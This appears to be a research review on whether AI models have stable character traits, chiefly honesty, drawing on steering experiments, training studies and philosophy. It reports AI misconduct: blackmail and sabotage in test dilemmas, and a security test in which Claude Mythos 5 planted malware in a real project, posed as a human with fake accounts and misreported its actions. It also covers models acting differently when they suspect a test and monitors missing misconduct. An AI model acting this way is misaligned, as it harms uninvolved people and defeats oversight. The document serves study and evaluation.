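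| Version of Qwen | Deceived | Someone entered the death room | Informed agent had a food room to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Steered, α = 0 | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| Steered, α = 12 | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| Steered, α = 24 | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Steered, α = 36 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Honesty training (CATCH) | 6% | 22% | 37% |

Both methods came from conversations in which a model reported its own mistakes, so their effects had to carry over to a very different kind of honesty. They also made Qwen honest even when this put it at a disadvantage, since the informed agent had a food room to itself much less often. Part of that disadvantage may come from the set-up, because the Gemma agents responded faster than Qwen and could act on its warnings before it had secured a room.

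The same direction-finding method worked in other settings. On MASK, steering raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. AuditBench uses models trained to hide a particular behaviour. An investigator with the steering tool uncovered it 80% to 90% of the time, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool. According to Casey and colleagues, CATCH matched selective steering on both tests and in the game Among Us.

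In Among Us, secret impostors lie to the other players, the crewmates. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' share of wins from 49% to 95%. But this steering also reduced Llama's general abilities, so the impostors may have lost partly because they played badly. A gentler version, which preserved more of those abilities, still raised the crewmates' share to 80%, which is stronger evidence that honesty made the difference.

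These results are hard to explain if every kind of dishonesty is a separate habit. But they come mostly from one research group and two models, and other traits may be less unified. Herbster and colleagues cite work that found different directions for different kinds of refusal, and a benchmark in which steering one trait often unintentionally changed others.

### Does the direction normally govern behaviour?

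Successful steering shows that a general cause of honesty can exist in a model, but not that this cause normally determines whether the model is honest. Similarly, alcohol makes many people more talkative in all sorts of situations, but it doesn't explain why some people are more talkative than others when sober.

The strong steering needed in Four Bridges is a reason for caution. At α = 0, the method moved activations that looked dishonest to the average position for honest answers, yet Qwen still deceived in 67% of runs. We would expect a much larger effect if that position normally determined whether Qwen was honest. Eliminating deception took a target 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average. That target is far from the honest answers that defined the direction, though it is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation describes averages over whole answers, which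 vary less than the activations for single words.

Steering also made the model more honest than it was before fine-tuning, rather than just restoring its usual disposition. Fine-tuning on financial data had lowered the model's MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4%.

For a better test, researchers could record each run's position along the honesty direction before the agent speaks, without steering the model, and check whether it predicts which runs are deceptive. If the same direction also predicted when agents break their announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma and make false reports at work, it would be a good candidate for a cause of honesty in the unsteered model.

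Even that result would explain only why one model is more honest on some occasions than on others. To explain why some models are more honest than others across games, researchers could measure how close each model's activations usually are to those it produces when it answers honestly, then test whether this predicts how the models rank in honesty. Each model has to be compared with its own honest answers because raw activations aren't directly comparable between networks.

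### Training that stays narrow and training that spreads

The best evidence on how training shapes dispositions comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used tests in which a model with a strong goal could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests:

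| Additional training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two kinds of training had almost the same effect on the tests but different effects in audits. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, while the model trained to give advice did best in an audit of misaligned behaviour. One test alone therefore can't show whether a low rate of misconduct comes from a narrow habit or a broader disposition.

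Released models followed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas like those in the tests, and the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way.

Kutasov and colleagues think that advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as the right answer. The quality of the explanations mattered. In one step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, misconduct rose to 19%. The rewriting may have improved the advice in several ways, so this doesn't prove that the reasoning was what reduced misconduct.

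Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour.

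A default character explains these results better than a collection of narrow habits does. A story about a patient AI can change how a model behaves under threat of shutdown if the model infers what kind of character it is from both the story and the threat. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name didn't affect what the AI could gain, so a purely strategic model should have behaved the same whatever the name.

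Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. If so, Claude imitated fictional AIs where the training of its default character was weak. Claude still misbehaved quite often under its own name, so the name alone was not enough to prevent this.

Teaching a model about its intended values can also change what it later learns from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about those values before fine-tuning them. Two models fine-tuned on the same examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed, so the difference must have come from how the models generalised from the examples.

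### How far does character training reach?

Training can easily improve a model's behaviour in one setting without improving it in others. Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, and it worked well for chat but not for agents that used tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the training conversations slightly improved behaviour in the fictional dilemmas. The tools were of no use in the training conversations, so even superficial variety seems to help.

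Lindsey (2026), writing from inside the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging. Alignment training often generalises poorly, Lindsey writes, and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments on advice and stories, which show that some training carries over to some new situations. But Lindsey's assessment is a good reason not to assume that character training works everywhere because it worked in a few tests.

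Narrow habits may also persist alongside a good character. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that much misconduct comes from drives and rules of thumb that training rewarded on hard-to-check tasks, rather than from one coherent goal. A model could then be sincerely committed to honesty in conversation and still overstate the results of its work, because training had rewarded overstatement.

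However, training against a specific fault sometimes generalizes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the targeted faults on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents worked on several benchmarks at once, which may have kept the methods from overfitting to one.

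The effects of the same training can spread further in some models than in others. OpenAI researchers reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved results on a wide range of other tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The training improved the model's behaviour in new subject areas and made it more resistant to prompts that assigned it a bad character. The effects were much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training examples weren't good enough for those models, or that the newer models had less room to improve.

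### Features that respond to both trait and situation

A model can have both a general feature and a conditional profile if the feature has different effects in different situations, or if some situations activate it more than others. Two studies looked for this inside small open models.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, searched an 8-billion-parameter model for features related to the Big Five traits. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation, so that the situation could not explain a difference in a feature's activity within a pair. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many separate features, to find features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other.

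The selected agreeableness feature was active in 202 of the 500 agreeable reactions and 45 of the disagreeable ones. After the researchers reworded the texts, it was active in 224 and 64, so it responded to more than particular words. Strengthening or weakening the selected features changed the model's answers in a separate set of everyday scenarios and its performance on social tasks.

This is evidence that a single feature can influence a trait in many situations. But the agreeableness feature was inactive in about 60% of the agreeable reactions, so it can't be the only way the model represents agreeableness. The selection criterion was also fairly lenient, since a feature only had to clearly change the answers to one test question.

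Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, found a larger role for the situation. They told two models to show either end of a Big Five personality trait while answering questions on 30 topics, and recorded which neurons (the network's individual units) became more or less active. The neurons involved in a trait varied with the topic, though similar topics tended to involve similar neurons. The largest differences between topics within one trait were about as large as the differences between traits.

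We would expect this if models had conditional profiles with a basis inside the network. But questions about different topics would activate different neurons even in a model with no personality. Wei and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing opposite characters on the same topic, though part of the pattern may still reflect subject matter. The models were also playing assigned characters, so the neurons may reflect how a model carries out an instruction rather than its usual disposition.

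The steering results suggest that a substantial part of a trait is general. Wei and colleagues chose which neurons to adjust based on the situation, and a judge model gave the answers an average of 9.59 out of 10 for expressing the intended trait. An earlier neuron-based method that did not tailor its adjustments to the situation scored 9.43. On a second set of questions, which covered all 30 topics evenly, the scores were 9.26 and 9.09. Tailoring helped, but the simpler method already achieved most of the effect. However, these scores only measure how clearly an answer expresses a trait, not how the model treats a partner.

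## What do these findings allow us to say about a model's character?

Tests support claims about how often one version of a model did something under particular conditions. They rarely support the claim that a model is honest, because that covers many untested situations. Most claims about a model's character fall between these two in scope, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

### What developers say they are aiming for

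The January version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to almost never lie to or deceive anyone it deals with, and rules out even white lies. Anthropic warns in the constitution that Claude may not always live up to the document's ideals. The company says it will be open about the differences, for example in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

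OpenAI's Model Spec is also a statement of aims. In it, OpenAI asks its models, by default, not to mislead users by lying or withholding information that matters. OpenAI has acknowledged that its released models do not fully follow the document.

Anthropic's standard of honesty covers everyone Claude deals with, while OpenAI's is mainly about the user, with separate rules to limit harm to others. A model that told its user the truth but lied to a stranger on the user's behalf would break Anthropic's standard but not necessarily OpenAI's.

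These documents help outsiders distinguish faults from behaviour the developer intended. Outsiders can learn from the constitution that Anthropic wants Claude to be honest, but they need tests to find out whether it is.

### The philosophical case against character

Gilbert Harman (1999) and John Doris (2002) argued that people have much less character than we usually think. In one of the experiments they drew on, John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent theology students to another building to give a talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of the students with time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry.

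Doris reasons that someone with a broad virtue, such as compassion or honesty, would show it in many kinds of situation, even under slight pressure not to. Few people seem to be this consistent, so Doris concludes that few people have broad virtues. Harman goes further and doubts that ordinary character traits exist at all.

The argument is stronger for language models in one way. Darley and Batson observed each student only once, so nobody knows whether a student who hurried past would have stopped if he had more time. Researchers can test the same model in different situations. GPT-5.2 became far less cooperative when its instructions were written as a list instead of prose, and no plausible virtue would depend on how instructions are formatted.

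### A model that bluffs but does not lie to its user

Suppose a model bluffs at poker against people who know the rules but never lies to its user. Philosophers have answered Harman and Doris in several ways, and each answer leads to a different conclusion about this model's character.

Doris accepts that people have local traits, which are stable within narrow limits. On this view, the model has two such traits, bluffing at poker and being truthful to users. Both descriptions may be accurate and useful, but we can't use them to predict what the model will do when it negotiates with a supplier by email, which is neither a card game nor a conversation with its user.

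Other philosophers reply that virtue is a rare achievement, so evidence that most people lack it can't show that nobody has it. In Stanley Milgram's best-known obedience experiment, 14 of the 40 participants refused to continue to the end. Training might likewise produce an honest model even if most models aren't honest. It would take strong evidence to show that a model was honest in this sense, though. Bluffing at poker would not count against it, but telling users the truth would count for little unless the model also did so when a lie would hide its mistakes or help it finish a task.

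Rachana Kamtekar (2004) and others also reply that character consists in responding sensibly to reasons, which can require different acts in different situations. Gopal Sreenivasan (2002) adds that in the early studies of children's honesty, the researchers decided which acts were dishonest. A child who pockets a stray coin may not think of it as stealing.

This reply treats the model's two habits as one principle, which is to mislead only people who have agreed to a game that allows it. Anthropic's standard of honesty is similar in that it makes an exception for "performative assertions", such as speaking as a character. The blogger thezvi discusses this exception in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* and gives Diplomacy as a case in which players have agreed that what they say may be false. Researchers can test the principle, because it predicts that the model won't lie to the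 supplier.

Someone can nearly always invent a principle afterwards that fits a model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 5 steered other players towards the deadly room, it might have been bluffing in a game that allowed bluffing, or deceiving players who hadn't agreed to it. The rules didn't settle which. So a principle is evidence of character only if somebody states it before the test and the model then follows it.

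### Is the character only a part?

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. They illustrate this with a guessing game in which the model says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user gives up, the model names an object. If the user then regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one.

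If a model is playing a character, honesty would be a trait of the character and not of the model, as in Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant. Shanahan and colleagues don't treat lies told in character as harmless, because a model with access to tools can do real damage when it plays a dangerous character.

If a model plays a role reliably, we can predict its behavior from that role. A user who wants to know whether an agent will report its mistakes doesn't need to know whether it is sincere, as long as it keeps playing an honest character. The idea that the model is playing a role is most useful when the role might change. It is a reason to test whether the model behaves differently when the text gives it a different role, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when the AI in a scenario had another name.

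### The attack on a software project

A security test in July 2026 shows how difficult these judgements can be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had several models try to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

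In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route into the network. After trying permitted methods without success, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the exercise was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It decided to plant malware in a GitHub project owned by people uninvolved in the test, expecting the machine to download it.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 then opened an account through an anonymity network, submitted the malicious code and emailed the project's maintainers while posing as a human. An outside programmer warned them that the code was malicious, and Mythos 5 created another false identity to vouch for it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model also called the problem an honest mistake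 and pretended to fix it while trying to put the malicious code back. The maintainers never accepted the code, and AISI (2026) concluded that the attack had caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen a model manipulate real people this way, in earlier incidents or in its own tests. It was slightly more lenient about the model exceeding the limits of its task, because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions had made it nearly impossible for those methods to succeed.

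During the run, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI said in August it didn't yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test. If the model sincerely believed this, its lies would be closer to bluffing in poker.

### Did Mythos 5 respond to reasons?

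Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI. They summarised the run, stopping where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and had the model continue from the summary with simulated tools. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, all suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the situation.

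After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it still attacked in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit order therefore greatly reduced attacks, while evidence of harm had almost no effect.

This is strong evidence against a sincere mistake. A model that misled only simulated people, or people who had agreed to it, would have stopped once it had good evidence that the maintainer was real and had not agreed. The role-play account fits the evidence better. Mythos 5 may have played a careful assistant when answering questions and a determined hacker when carrying out the task. Each role would be fairly predictable on its own, but anyone who used the assistant's answers to predict the hacker's actions would have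 been wrong in all 25 runs.

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which is common in real projects. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers suggest that this is motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task, but they can't confirm this without more information about its training.

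Bot Mutiny reports that timing mattered when Anthropic replayed the run from various points without real internet access. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum builds up.

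Together, these results suggest that Mythos 5 usually holds back if it considers the harm before it commits to a plan, but usually carries on if the evidence arrives later. However, both sets of experiments started from the same incident, so researchers would have to find the pattern in other tasks before treating it as a general feature of the model.

Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

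### Did newer models improve?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, several times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason that appeared in its private reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
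|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
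| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same attack rate but probably not the same disposition. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it predicted that the attack would be difficult, so it might attack if the exercise were easier.

Before the incident, Anthropic stated in a system card that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. In these exercises, Mythos 5's rate was 60% and Opus 4.8's was 8%. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate may be higher. Even so, the system card comparison poorly predicted the models' behaviour in this kind of task.

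The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, a large apparent improvement. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI is more cautious, because the newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test also has a conditional profile, but that profile would not reassure its users.

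In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but it is still unclear whether Claude does so. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites an analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of audits, this activity suggested that the model had recognised a test and that this had influenced a choice, compared with 35% for the earlier Mythos 5.1. But cheema found that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Researchers could estimate this by using activation steering to weaken the model's suspicion and measuring whether the attack rate rises.

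In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. But its instructions put these targets out of bounds whether or not they were real. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) shows that it attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models, so newer releases are not always better behaved.

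### How much evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence needed | How far the evidence on Mythos 5 goes |
|---|---|---|
| This version did X at this rate here | Repeated runs and a description of the set-up | It meets this standard, with a rate of 60% in simulated exercises |
| This version tends to do X in situations of this kind | Many scenarios with different wording | The 100 scenarios are good evidence for security exercises |
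| This version does X in situation A and Y in situation B | A pattern that recurs in new tasks, after someone has predicted it | The pattern is clear, but mostly from one incident |
| This version is more honest than that one | The same tests for both, in several kinds of setting | It did worst in this kind of test, which says little about other kinds |
| This model is honest | Honesty in many settings, including when lying pays and when the model doesn't suspect a test | The incident is strong evidence against it |

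Broad claims are easier to refute than to establish. One well-documented campaign of lies to strangers is enough to refute the claim that Mythos 5 is reliably honest, but no single good result could establish that Opus 5.5 is. The claim that "Claude" is honest is broader still, because it covers future versions, which may behave differently.

Even the narrowest claim has a margin of error. If a model never does something in n independent runs, the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is about 3/n. For Opus 5.5, which made no attacks in 300 runs, that is 1%. But those runs covered only 100 scenarios, three times each, so if a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the limit is closer to 3%. A company that ran 10,000 similar tasks could see as many as 100 to 300 attacks without contradicting the test.

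### What a system card or a buyer should report

System cards often summarise a model's behaviour in a phrase. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. The change was reasonable, but a buyer can't use the estimate to work out how often the model will deceive someone.

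For each claim about honesty or another social disposition, a system card would be more useful if it gave:

- the exact version, the system prompt, the harness and which safeguards were on
- the number of scenarios, the number of runs of each and the margin of error
- what counted as a lie, who heard it and whether that person had agreed to a game that allows lying
- separate rates for different situations, and the model's apparent reasons for holding back
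- how often the model suspected a test, and how its behaviour changed when researchers reduced that suspicion.

For Mythos 5, such a report might begin, "In 500 runs of 100 simulated security exercises, with safeguards against hacking switched off, this version tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party 60% of the time." Anyone who wants to call the model dishonest can then cite that figure as evidence.

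A buyer should report the same details about the whole system they intend to use, because safeguards can change the outcome even if the model's disposition stays the same. Mythos 5 is essentially the same model as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the general public with stronger safeguards. Anthropic believes these would have flagged the attack immediately. This gives a buyer reason to worry less about this particular attack, but it doesn't make the model's account of what it is doing trustworthy. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in another incident involving Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made it look justified. A buyer should therefore test the agent on tasks like their own, check what it actually did, and repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the harness changes.
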